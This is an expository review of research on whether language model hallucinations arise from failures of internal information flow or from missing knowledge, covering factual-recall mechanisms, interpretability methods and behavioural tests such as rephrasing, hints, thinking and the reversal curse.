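# Do language model hallucinations come from breakdowns in internal information flow or from missing knowledge?

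## The two accounts and how a language model recalls a fact

A language model is a program that continues a text one small piece at a time. A hallucination is a fluent output that is false, or that the prompt does not support, whatever its cause. For example, a model given the words "Barack Obama was born in the city of" should continue with "Honolulu", but it may produce "Chicago" instead. This example comes from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025).

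When a language model says that Obama was born in Chicago, it may have no record of his birthplace and be guessing, or it may contain the correct fact but fail to use it in producing the answer. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) point out in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* that the right fix depends on which explanation is correct. A model that lacks the fact has to consult an outside source or decline to answer, while one that contains it may need only a different prompt or an adjustment to its internal computation.

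The usual labels for hallucinations do not help decide between the two accounts, because they describe what an output conflicts with rather than what caused it. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes factuality hallucinations, which contradict real-world facts or cannot be verified, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the user's instruction, a supplied text or the model's own earlier steps. A model that credits Thomas Edison with the telephone makes a factuality error. It makes a faithfulness error if it places the source of the Nile in mountain ranges when summarising a text that names the Great Lakes region. Either error could have several causes. The survey traces factual contradictions to problems in capturing, storing and expressing knowledge, so its explanation covers both accounts.

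A model can draw on facts from two places. Some sit in its weights (also called parameters), the numbers that training sets; researchers call these facts parametric knowledge. Others come in with the prompt. With that distinction the two accounts can take an exact form:

- There is a knowledge gap when the fact needed for the right answer is neither in the weights nor in the prompt.
- There is a flow breakdown when the needed information is in the weights or the prompt but does not reach the layer and the position in the text where the answer forms.

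Each account has a strong form, in which its proposed cause produces all hallucinations, and a weak form, in which it produces some. Only the strong forms exclude each other. Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, attribute a strong flow hypothesis to Binkowski and colleagues, who proposed in 2025 that hallucinations are a direct consequence of bottlenecks in the movement of information. Jalilifard and colleagues come close to this view themselves when they interpret hallucinations as failures to integrate information from the prompt, though they leave open how genuine knowledge gaps differ from such failures. Researchers more often assume the strong knowledge-gap account than argue for it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, observe that researchers often interpret errors about rare facts as limits of memorisation.

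Neither account looks defensible in its strong form. Questions about events after a model's training data ends are a counterexample to the strong flow account, because the weights cannot hold facts that no training text contained. The strong gap account conflicts with cases in which a model answers a question correctly on every attempt under one prompt but wrongly under a similar one. Researchers have yet to establish how large a share of errors each cause accounts for, and whether anyone can tell which cause produced a given error by examining the model's internals.

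### From a prompt to a next word

Almost all current language models are transformers, which first split their input into tokens, or words and parts of words. The name "Pietro Mennea" can become "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". For simplicity, we can count each word in the Obama prompt as one token. This gives eight positions, with "Obama" as the last token of the subject and "of" as the last token of the prompt. The model makes its prediction from the last token, so any information that influences the answer has to reach that position.

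Each token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, and each layer adds two things to it:

x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

Here x(i, ℓ) is the vector at position i after layer ℓ, a is the output of the layer's attention part, and m is the output of its feed-forward part. Each layer adds to the vector, so researchers call the running total at each position the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix with one row for every token in its vocabulary. This gives a score for each possible next token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

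The attention part consists of attention heads, components that copy information from earlier positions to the current one. At position i a head computes

sum over j of A(i, j) · v(j)

where j runs over the current and all earlier positions, v(j) is a transformed version of the vector at position j, and A(i, j) is a weight. The weights at each position add up to one. The head obtains them by comparing a "query" computed from position i with a "key" computed from position j, so the weight that a token receives depends on what its own vector contains. That detail becomes important further on. Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions.

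The feed-forward part, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Several research groups treat these layers as a kind of key-value memory, in which a pattern in the incoming vector triggers the addition of stored content. On this view, when the vector at "Obama" enters an early MLP layer, the layer adds facts about Obama to it.

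### Three steps of factual recall

The standard description of how these parts work together comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). Geva, Bastings and colleagues studied two models, GPT-2 (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion parameters), on about 1,200 prompts each. Every prompt named a subject and a relation but left out the attribute, as in "Beats Music is owned by", and they kept only prompts that the model completed correctly.

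Geva and colleagues found that the vector at the last subject token gains information about the subject in the early and middle layers, a process they call enrichment. They translated the vector into vocabulary words, took the top 50, and measured what share, excluding common words, appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For Joe Montana, GPT-J's list included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". The share came close to 50 per cent in the upper layers. The average of the subject's starting vectors gave only 4.1 per cent in GPT-2 and 11.5 per cent in GPT-J, so most of the information is added during processing. It comes mainly from the MLP layers. Zeroing ten consecutive early MLP layers in GPT-2 cut the share by about 88 per cent, while zeroing the attention parts cut it by less than 30 per cent.

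Meanwhile, information about the relation moves to the last token. Blocking attention from the last position to the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the correct answer by 35 to 45 per cent. This happened in earlier layers than those where blocking attention to the subject had an effect.

Then attention heads in the upper layers extract the answer. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60 per cent. In 68.2 per cent of the GPT-2 prompts, the eventual answer was the top word in the output of at least one attention layer at the last position. In the subject's vector, the same word ranked about thousandth on average. So the heads use the relation, which has already reached the last position, to select the answer from the many candidates in the subject's vector.

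If the Obama prompt follows this pattern, the early layers add information associated with him to the vector at "Obama", such as the presidency, Hawaii, Honolulu and Chicago. The vector at "of" comes to encode that the next word should be a city of birth. Attention heads in the upper layers at "of" then read the matching information from "Obama", and "Honolulu" becomes the most likely next word.

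Later papers divide the process slightly differently. In the original version, the second step moves the relation, and the subject's information moves only as part of extraction. In Cheang and colleagues' version, the second step moves the subject's information to the last token through attention in the middle layers, and the upper layers then extract the attribute. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses only two steps and counts this movement as part of enrichment. Enrichment, propagation and extraction are convenient names for the steps in Cheang and colleagues' version, in which the model builds up the subject's attributes, moves them to the last token, and selects the one that answers the prompt. A failure of "propagation" in one paper can therefore be a failure of "extraction" or "enrichment" in another.

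The description has held up in outline, and the 2026 paper *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* treats something close to it as the canonical picture. The paper also lists refinements, including evidence that the contributions of several mechanisms add together. Three other findings are directly relevant to what a "breakdown" could be.

Where facts are stored varies between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the causal tests on 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models depended on early MLP layers, as expected. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention layers contributed more. The four models they present in detail have only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so the result is limited evidence about where large models store facts, but it does suggest that a diagnosis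 made in one model family may not hold in another.

Models also have several routes to the same fact. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, searched Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B for the smallest sets of layers that must process a subject before the model can give an attribute of that subject. For a prompt about Angela Merkel's mother tongue, they fed the layers outside the set vectors from a prompt about Bill Gates and checked that the answer stayed "German". Most facts needed more than one layer, and the necessary layers were often not adjacent. Most facts also had at least one alternative set, deeper and longer than the one the model normally uses, so damage to one route need not produce an error.

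Finally, *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) reports that some information about the subject moves into the words of the relation before any reaches the last token. Blocking that early movement in the prompt "Mike Trout plays the sport of" lowered the correct sport from second to fourth place in what one attention head drew from the relation. In a similar prompt about Michael Jordan, the correct sport rose from second to first, so single examples deserve little weight here. Still, cutting only the direct link from the subject to the last token does not block every route.

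Geva and colleagues looked only at correct answers, a limitation that matters more than these refinements. The three steps therefore describe successful recall, and using them to classify errors is a further hypothesis that later work had to test.

### The instruments

The logit lens applies the model's final scoring step directly to a vector from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. This produces a ranking of words by their scores at that point. Geva and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both use it, and both caution that it only approximates what a vector contains, especially in early layers.

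Activation patching replaces an internal vector in one run of the model with the vector from another run to see whether the output changes. Choe and colleagues, for example, added noise to the subject's starting vectors until recall got worse, then restored the original output of one component at a time. The gain in the probability of the correct answer measures that component's causal effect. The method can mislead. In the Qwen models, restoring early attention improved recall a great deal, but severing it in a second test hardly hurt recall, and Choe and colleagues needed a third intervention to resolve the conflict.

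Attention blocking, which Geva and colleagues call attention knockout, sets the attention weight A(i, j) between two chosen positions to zero to test whether the output depends on that link. Because information may already have passed between the positions in an earlier layer, the researchers blocked a window of layers at once, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. This reduces such leakage but does not rule it out.

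A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict something, such as whether an answer is false, from a model's internal signals. Jalilifard and colleagues train a linear probe, which does little more than compute a weighted sum of its inputs, on statistics of attention patterns. If a probe can predict errors, the signals contain information about them, but this doesn't show whether the model uses that information to produce its answers.

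AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures such a detector's performance as the probability that it ranks a random hallucination above a random correct answer. A score of 0.5 is chance, 1.0 is perfect, and 0.8 means the detector orders four out of five such pairs correctly.

All of these except AUROC require access to a model's internals, so most of the internal evidence on hallucination comes from open models of roughly 7 to 32 billion parameters. The evidence on the largest commercial models is behavioural, meaning researchers vary the question and compare the answers.

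### Four imagined errors

The definitions look clean until one applies them. Four imagined errors show where they hold and where they give way.

Suppose the prompt is "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", the model's weights contain nothing about this person, and the output is "Portland". The model has nothing to enrich the subject with and nothing to move. Under the definition above, this is a knowledge gap and not a breakdown in information flow, even if little information appears to move inside the model. The gap explains why the model doesn't produce the right city, but a separate explanation is needed for why it names a city at all instead of abstaining (declining to answer or stating that it does not know).

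Suppose that, in the Obama example, the weights do contain "Honolulu" but the last token never receives it. This is the flow account's central case, and it can arise in two ways. The vector at "Obama" may contain "Honolulu" while the attention heads at "of" fail to pick it up. Or the fact may be in the MLP weights while the subject vector fails to trigger it, so enrichment never loads it. In the second situation, the logit lens would show no trace of "Honolulu", just as if the weights had never contained the fact. A fact missing from the vectors may therefore still be in the weights. Yu and colleagues nevertheless interpret poor enrichment as a lack of knowledge, and *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses one label, confabulation, for errors from memory that is "absent or inaccessible". Both choices are reasonable for their purposes, but they group together errors that the two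 accounts explain differently.

The two accounts disagree about the example that usually introduces this subject. "Obama" and "Chicago" occur together very often in the texts on which models train. Suppose enrichment loads "Chicago" strongly, attention carries it to the last token, and the model outputs it as his birthplace. A defender of the flow account can argue that "Honolulu" was present and the selection step failed to choose it. Yu and colleagues describe a class of errors this way, as failures of upper attention heads to pick the right item, and they find that the subjects involved have stronger ties to the wrong answer than to the right one. Cheang and colleagues conclude instead that, in errors of this sort, the model carries out the same process that yields correct answers, and the process delivers what training tied most closely to the subject. They call these errors associated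 hallucinations, false answers that depend strongly on what the model has learned about the subject.

The disagreement is partly about definitions. Taken literally, the definitions make an error a flow breakdown if "Honolulu" is in the weights but does not reach the output, even though no component did anything unusual. They make it a knowledge gap if "Honolulu" is not in the weights, even though information flowed freely. Whether the internal process differs from normal recall is a factual question. If it does not, "breakdown" is the wrong word, and there is no damaged link to find. "Normal recall of a wrong association" is better treated as a third explanation than as a subtype of either account.

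In the last imagined error, "Honolulu" reaches the last token and ranks first in, say, layer 24 of 32, but later layers push "Chicago" above it. The knowledge-gap account cannot explain this error, because the model had the fact. Whether the error counts as a flow breakdown depends on where one takes the answer to form. If it forms in the layer where the right item first arrives and leads, the information was delivered and something else went wrong. If it forms in the final layer, the information was lost on the way. The first, stricter reading is preferable, because under the second, every wrong answer to a question whose answer the model stores is a flow breakdown by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise.

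### Why weak flow does not identify a breakdown

Several lines of research measure how much information moves inside a model and find that less moves, or that it moves in a more disordered pattern, when the answer is false. Because of how attention is calculated, these findings are not evidence for the flow account.

Through one attention head, the last token receives the attention weight times the content, A(last, subject) · v(subject), summed over the subject's tokens. This product can be small because the weight is small, which would fit a failure to read information that is present at the subject. It can also be small, or useless, because the content is poor. The weights alone do not separate the two possibilities, because a head computes them from the keys, and the keys come from the same vectors as the content. A subject vector that holds little information may therefore also attract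 little attention, so missing knowledge can itself cause weak information flow.

Data from Cheang and colleagues fit this. They sorted the false answers of two open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, by blocking attention from the subject and measuring how far the output distribution shifted. If the shift was no larger than the average for correct answers, they labelled the answer an unassociated hallucination, one that does not depend strongly on what the model has learned about the subject. Their example is the answer "Portland" for Brenda Johnston. In these answers, information flow from the subject to the last token was markedly weaker. They acknowledge that this is partly a result of the method, since they used attention blocking to sort the answers. But the subject vectors, which played no direct part in the sorting, were also weaker. In the middle layers of LLaMA-3-8B, they were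 about 95 per cent as long as those for correct answers. Among the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, unassociated hallucinations made up 94 per cent of all answers.

Weak flow is compatible with both accounts, so measuring it cannot distinguish between them. In many of these answers from models of this size, flow is probably weak because the model learned little about the obscure subject and had little information to pass on. But this is not proven for any single answer, because a rare fact may be in the weights but hard to reach, and a fact that enrichment never loads would produce the same weak flow.

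Researchers on both sides acknowledge that an apparent breakdown in information flow may reflect missing knowledge. Yu and colleagues write that poor enrichment in the lower layers "will inevitably compromise" the later selection by attention, so a disturbance in the upper layers may only be a consequence of that earlier failure. Jalilifard and colleagues note that their measure of attention cannot separate impaired sharing of context from gaps in parametric knowledge. Establishing a breakdown requires evidence that the right item was available at an earlier point and missing at a later one, as well as an intervention on the link between them that restores the right answer.

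### What each account predicts

The two accounts do part company when someone changes the conditions and asks again.

| Test | If the cause is a knowledge gap | If the cause is a flow breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the question | Errors persist under every wording, apart from lucky guesses | Some wordings bring out the right answer |
| Restore the missing signal by patching | No run of the same model can supply the signal from its weights, so there is nothing to restore | Restoring the signal at the failed step brings back the right answer |
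| Put the answer in the prompt | The error disappears | The error disappears if only recall from the weights had failed; it may persist if the model fails to move information from the prompt |

The third test, which puts the answer in the prompt, can distinguish the two accounts only if the error persists. A persistent error counts against a knowledge gap, because by definition there is none when the prompt supplies the fact. An error that disappears fits both accounts, since the model can now copy what it previously had to recall.

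Patching gives the most direct evidence, but only if the replacement vector comes from a run in which the model produced the fact from its own weights. If the donor run had "Honolulu" in its prompt, the patch supplies the fact from outside. A corrected answer then shows that the last steps work when they receive the fact, but not whether the weights contained it. A failed patch is also ambiguous, because the experimenter may have restored the wrong layer or too few layers.

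Rephrasing requires no access to a model's internals, so it is the main method for studying commercial models. Calderon and colleagues base their definitions on it. They count a fact as encoded if, in at least one setting that resembles its likely source, such as a Wikipedia passage cut off just before the answer, the model reproduces it in more than half of the responses that a grader could mark right or wrong. They count it as known only if the model meets the same threshold on every question in a differently worded set. A fact that passes the first test but fails the second is stored but not reliably accessible, which makes it a recall failure.

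Whether a fact counts as stored depends on how strict the tests are, because a model can store a fact weakly or strongly. Simhi and colleagues describe knowledge as a spectrum, from almost no association between question and answer to a strong one. They study only the two ends, and they still find errors at the strong end. For example, Mistral-7B-v0.3 correctly places the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean when the prompt opens with three sample questions and correct answers. It answers the Pacific when the prompt instead asks for entirely factual and precise answers and gives only one sample.

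A pure knowledge gap cannot explain that switch, but the cause need not be a signal that failed to arrive. Two associations of similar strength may have competed, with the wording of the prompt determining which one prevailed. Recall failure is a behavioural finding that the model gives the fact in one setting but not in another. Rephrasing the prompt cannot show which internal step was responsible.

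## Missing facts and facts the model stores but fails to recall

Nobody can search a model's weights for a sentence, so the claim that a model lacks a fact is only as reliable as the tests that failed to bring the fact out. A single wrong answer is weak evidence. Ten wrong answers to the same question are stronger evidence, but the model might still complete the sentence from which it learned the fact, or pick the right answer from a list. Tests that give the model more help find more stored facts, but they are also easier to pass without the fact, because a hint can supply part of the answer.

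### Asking the question again

The simplest way to test whether a model knows a fact is to ask the same question repeatedly. Simhi and colleagues asked three open models, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, each question six times. They generated one answer with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and the other five with random sampling. If none of the six contained the right answer, they labelled the error HK-, a hallucination without the required knowledge. If all six did, they treated the fact as well known and asked again under a changed prompt. They labelled a wrong answer to the changed prompt HK+, a hallucination despite knowledge. They left out questions that a model got right between one and five times, so their figures don't measure what share of all errors belongs to each type.

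The mildest of the four changed prompts is the request for factual and precise answers that led Mistral to misplace the Java Trench. Another has an invented character say that the questions are very hard, and a third tells a story, complete with typing errors, about a weak student who only needs to pass a test. The harshest opens with three sample questions that have wrong answers. Across all four prompts, the models got 4 to 24 per cent of the well-known facts wrong. On the TriviaQA question set, the error rate was 4 to 5 per cent with the mildest prompt and 11 to 18 per cent with the harshest. On a second set, Natural Questions, it was 8 to 12 per cent with the mildest and 16 to 24 per cent with the harshest.

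The high figures are the weakest evidence about recall, since a model that has just read three wrong answers may simply continue the pattern. The errors under the mildest prompt are harder to explain this way. Among questions that two models both knew well, their HK+ errors had little overlap, so the questions alone don't explain the errors.

Simhi and colleagues then added an instruction to be factual and precise "regardless of any issues in the text". It fixed 9 to 51 per cent of HK+ errors, depending on the model and prompt, but only 0.8 to 3.2 per cent of HK- errors. This supports the distinction, although the contrast is partly a result of the experiment's design. HK+ errors are by definition errors on questions that the model answers correctly under an ordinary prompt, so almost any change might restore the correct answer. Even with the mildest prompt, which already contained nearly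 the same instruction, adding it again fixed 17 to 34 per cent of the errors. In many of these cases, the model seems to have been close to choosing the correct answer. The model's confidence doesn't reliably separate the two types of error either, so *HACK* (2025), by Simhi and a larger team, classifies hallucinations by the model's certainty as well as its knowledge.

Six failed attempts are also weak evidence that a model lacks a fact. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) drew 128 answers per question from three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. They removed every test question that shared a fact with the training questions, so the training could not teach the models the test answers. Accuracy still rose by an average of about 27 per cent in relative terms. Llama-3.1-8B improved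 from 30 to 46 per cent on Natural Questions.

The gains depended on how often a model had already produced the right answer by chance. Training corrected about 52 per cent of errors on questions where 9 to 16 of the 128 samples had been right, and 6 to 13 per cent where none had been. Some of those last corrections may be better guesses, but a model can evidently store a fact that it fails to produce in 128 attempts. Training brought no meaningful improvement on SimpleQA, a set of obscure questions that the models initially answered with 4 to 5 per cent accuracy. Either missing facts or a lack of correct answers to reward would explain this.

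### Supplying the original context

Calderon and colleagues make the test easier by showing the model the text in which it probably encountered the fact. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. One of them is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

Each fact comes with ten questions. Two test whether the model stores, or "encodes", the fact. In these, the model sees the article up to the point where the answer should appear, typically about 100 words, and either completes the sentence or answers a question about it. Four more test whether the model knows the fact without that text. Two of these are direct questions, which name the band and ask for the bassist, one in the article's wording and one in everyday language. The other two are reverse questions,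 which name Paterson and ask for the band. The last four repeat the knowledge questions as multiple choice.

Thirteen models from Google and OpenAI answered every question eight times without thinking and eight times with it. Thinking here means writing out intermediate text before the answer. Another model graded the responses, and the grade of a question q is

g(q) = correct responses / (correct + incorrect responses)

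A model encodes a fact if g(q) exceeds 0.5 on either encoding question, and knows it if g(q) exceeds 0.5 on all four knowledge questions. The encoding questions always run without thinking, because a model that thinks might work out the answer from other facts. Every fact then falls into one of five profiles:

- Direct recall: the model encodes the fact and knows it without thinking.
- Recall with thinking: the model encodes the fact but knows it only with thinking.
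- Recall failure: the model encodes the fact but does not know it even with thinking.
- Encoding failure: the model neither encodes nor knows the fact.
- Inference without encoding: the model does not encode the fact but knows it with thinking, perhaps by reasoning from other facts, by guessing, or because the encoding questions missed it.

The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for seven of the models that Calderon and colleagues tested. The last column, calculated from the recall and encoding failures, shows how many of the facts still unknown after thinking are missing by this test.

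| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Inference without encoding | Encoding failures as % of both failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 13 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 | 1.0 | 28 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 0.5 | 42 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 35.3 | 0.9 | 52 |
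| Gemma 3 4B | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 56.7 | 0.4 | 66 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 0.5 | 87 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encode 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. When they answer without thinking, however, the Gemini 3 models fail to recall roughly a quarter of all the facts, and GPT-5 roughly a third. The paper gives this range as 25 to 33 per cent in one place and 26 to 34 per cent in another. GPT-5.2, though newer than GPT-5, encodes somewhat fewer facts, at 92 per cent.

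By this test, missing facts account for most failures in the smallest model and few in the largest ones. Gemma 3 12B and 27B fall in between, at 52 and 42 per cent. Most of the evidence on hallucination from model internals comes from open models of about this size. If an experiment on such a model doesn't sort errors by cause, its results probably reflect a mixture of missing and unrecalled facts, and that mixture will be different in a frontier model.

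Rare facts show the same shift. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 per cent of the popular facts and 94.5 per cent of the rare ones. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6 per cent of the popular ones but only 63.3 per cent of the rare ones. The difference in encoding was much larger in Gemma 3 4B. So an error about an obscure person may come from missing knowledge in a small model and from failed recall in a large one.

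Calderon and colleagues found near-complete encoding for facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, which are very probably in the training data. The result could differ for facts from a local newspaper or a specialist archive, and they caution that their findings may not apply to other kinds of text. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, are also no longer the latest.

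### How the definitions widen the gap

Passing one of two questions with helpful context is much easier than passing all four without it, so the two scores would differ somewhat even if recall worked fairly well.

The reverse questions have the largest measurable effect. GPT-5 meets the four-question standard for knowing a fact on about 65 per cent of the facts it encodes, going by the figures in the table. The share is 82.9 per cent on the two direct questions alone and 74 per cent on the two reverse questions alone. Dropping the reverse questions would therefore cut the shortfall from about 35 per cent of encoded facts to 17. Across the larger models, 40 to 50 per cent of the unknown facts fail only on the reverse questions. Both encoding questions have the same answer as the direct questions, so the encoding test does not check whether the model stores the fact in the reverse direction.

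The second wording of each question matters less. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical comparisons between the formal and everyday wordings and found no significant difference after correcting for the number of tests. But these tests compare overall success rates. A model could fail on different facts under each wording and still have the same success rate, and requiring it to pass every question would then exclude both sets of facts. Simhi and colleagues did find that individual answers changed when they altered the instructions and examples around a question, but they did not reword the question itself.

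The text about Love and Money names the band's other members, its city and the year it formed. These details may help the model find a fact it stores, as Calderon and colleagues intend, but they may also help it guess. The researchers limited guessing by selecting facts that the preceding text does not give away and by having the model answer the encoding questions without thinking. The opposite error, classing a stored fact as not encoded, seems rare for facts that are easy to recall, since fewer than 0.5 per cent of facts were known without thinking but not encoded.

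Several checks support the main pattern. Calderon and colleagues repeated the analysis with five other thresholds in place of 0.5. Even at 0.99, frontier models encoded nearly all the facts, and stricter thresholds made recall failures a larger part of the total. A second grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with the first on 98.2 per cent of 4,160 responses. Different ways of handling ungradable responses barely changed the results. Reverse questions remained harder when the researchers included facts the models did not encode, and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places.

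None of these checks changes the asymmetry between requiring one success out of two and requiring four out of four. The size of the recall gap therefore depends on how knowledge is defined, and "a quarter to a third" reflects a demanding standard. There is a gap whichever definition is used, and with the reverse questions removed, GPT-5 still fails on about one in six of the facts it can produce in context.

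### Hints and recognition

A hint much smaller than a paragraph of context can also bring out a right answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models only the first token of the correct answer (perhaps "Hon" for "Honolulu") and let them continue. They excluded single-token answers because the hint would have been the whole answer. On three sets of English questions, the hint corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model, and a plausible but wrong one also lowered it in checks on Llama-3.1.

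Sok and colleagues accept that a corrected answer does not prove that the model stores the fact, because the hint itself carries information. A model that knows only that the answer is a Pacific city could get from "Hon" to "Honolulu". They offer two further pieces of evidence that the model stores the fact. Most of the corrected errors also disappeared when the model reasoned before answering, without any hint. And when a correct and a wrong beginning had the same answer type and had been equally probable beforehand, models continued the correct one more confidently.

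Sok and colleagues see their results as agreeing with those of Calderon and colleagues, but the effect of model size does not fit well with this view. If missing facts cause most errors in small models and recall failures cause most errors in large ones, the share of errors that a hint can correct should rise with size. In models of up to 72 billion parameters, that share stayed between 40 and 50 per cent for all but the three weakest. Both results can be right, because the question sets differ and a hint may help small models guess. However, this makes the number of errors corrected by a hint a poor measure of how many facts a model stores.

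Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, go a step further and supply complete answers. They collect correct and wrong candidates for each question, give every candidate a score, and define how well the model knows the answer, relative to that scoring method, as

K = pairs in which the correct answer outscores the wrong one / all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer

The score can come from the model's outputs, such as the probability of generating the candidate or of answering "True" when the prompt asks whether the candidate is right. It can also come from a linear probe that reads the model's internal vectors. If the probe gives a clearly higher average K than every output-based score, the paper concludes that the model has hidden knowledge.

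For instance, when asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model number with a BMW engine, Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. Output probability ranked the correct answer higher in 3 of the 8 pairs of correct and wrong answers (K = 3/8). The probe ranked both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all four wrong ones (K = 1).

Across about 1,700 questions and three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, K was on average 40 per cent higher when measured with the probe than with the best output-based score, ranging from 14 per cent higher for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. For 56 per cent of the questions, all of the roughly 1,000 answers the model generated were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues then added the correct answer by hand, and on 9 per cent of all questions the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate. The share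 falls to 7.2 per cent if the correct answer must also have an output probability below 1 per cent.

Repeated sampling would count every one of those cases as missing knowledge. But they make up only about a sixth of the questions that 1,000 attempts could not answer (9 per cent out of 56 per cent). For the rest, the probe did not single out the right answer either, and many of those facts may really be missing.

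Recognising an answer is also easier than producing it. The probe can score "Volvo Buses" only after someone writes the name into the input, and the model then processes it together with the question. A high score suggests that the weights connect the two, but the model may still be unable to get from the question alone to the name. Recognition tests can nonetheless show differences between facts that a model fails to recall. In *Weakness Localization Is Not Enough* (2026), 37.8 per cent of the cases in which a model failed to recall a fact still passed a recognition test for it.

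### What thinking recovers

Thinking differs from these tests because the model generates any useful text itself instead of receiving a hint. Calderon and colleagues found that, in models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that the model encoded but did not recall directly, and fewer than 20 per cent of the facts that it did not encode. Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20.1 percentage points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones. For GPT-5, the difference between direct and reverse questions shrank from 9 points to 2 with thinking.

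Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Thinking might make the answers more varied, so that one of eight is more likely to be right. It might also let the model infer the answer from other facts, or help it find the stored fact. They reject variety as the main cause in models trained to think, because thinking also raised the number of questions these models answered correctly almost every time. In the Gemma 3 models, which received only an instruction to reason step by step, correct answers became more available but less consistent, so variety may be the better explanation for those models.

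Inference is harder to rule out. Calderon and colleagues favour better recall as the explanation because the questions need no chain of reasoning and the gains fall mostly on encoded facts. But a model that stores a fact probably also stores more of the related facts from which it could infer the answer, and they concede that inference would partly produce the same pattern.

In a more controlled experiment, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original (*Thinking to Recall*). Accuracy rose from 20.6 per cent when the model answered directly to 26.2 per cent with the filler on a corrected version of SimpleQA, and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions about people and things. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so switching the model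 into its thinking mode does not explain all of the improvement. Very long filler made results worse.

This result is the clearest behavioural evidence that not all errors come from missing knowledge. The repeated sentence contains no facts, so whatever produced the additional correct answers was already in the weights. Each filler token gives the model another position at which its layers can process the question before the answer begins. Recalling some facts may take more processing than a direct answer allows.

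Filler alone never helped as much as real reasoning, and the content of the reasoning explains much of the gap. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had written while thinking, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the model the remaining facts with thinking switched off. These facts helped more than filler of similar length. When asked directly for the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered "Jitari Malla", but it gave the correct name, Birendra, after receiving a list of the first nine.

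Writing down facts before answering can also mislead a model, because it may invent some of them. On the SimpleQA questions, 41.4 per cent of the reasoning texts with only correct facts ended in a correct answer, compared with 26.4 per cent of those with at least one false fact. The difference was smaller among texts for the same question. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) reports that reasoning models do not produce their best reasoning for recalling facts unless a prompt or further training encourages it.

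### Facts stored in one direction

Reverse questions produce a large part of the measured recall failures, and they are the clearest case of a recall failure that need not be a breakdown in information flow. In 2024 Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse," in which models that learn "A is B" from training text often cannot answer a question that starts from B. For example, a model may learn that Love and Money's bassist was Bobby Paterson and still be unable to name the band when asked about Paterson.

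Calderon and colleagues argue that this is a failure of recall and that the model stores the association in both directions. They base this on the multiple-choice test, which gave the models four options. Nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. The researchers reason that models without the reverse association should struggle in this format too.

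That inference is doubtful because the options include "Love and Money". Once the name is in the prompt, the model can use the association it learned, from the band to its bassist, and check whether the result matches the question, so it needs to have stored the fact only in that direction. Thinking may work similarly. Gekhman and colleagues observed that reasoning texts often list candidate answers, and a model that writes down several bands can check each one the same way. This would explain why thinking nearly closes the gap for GPT-5, even if the model stores no link from Paterson to the band.

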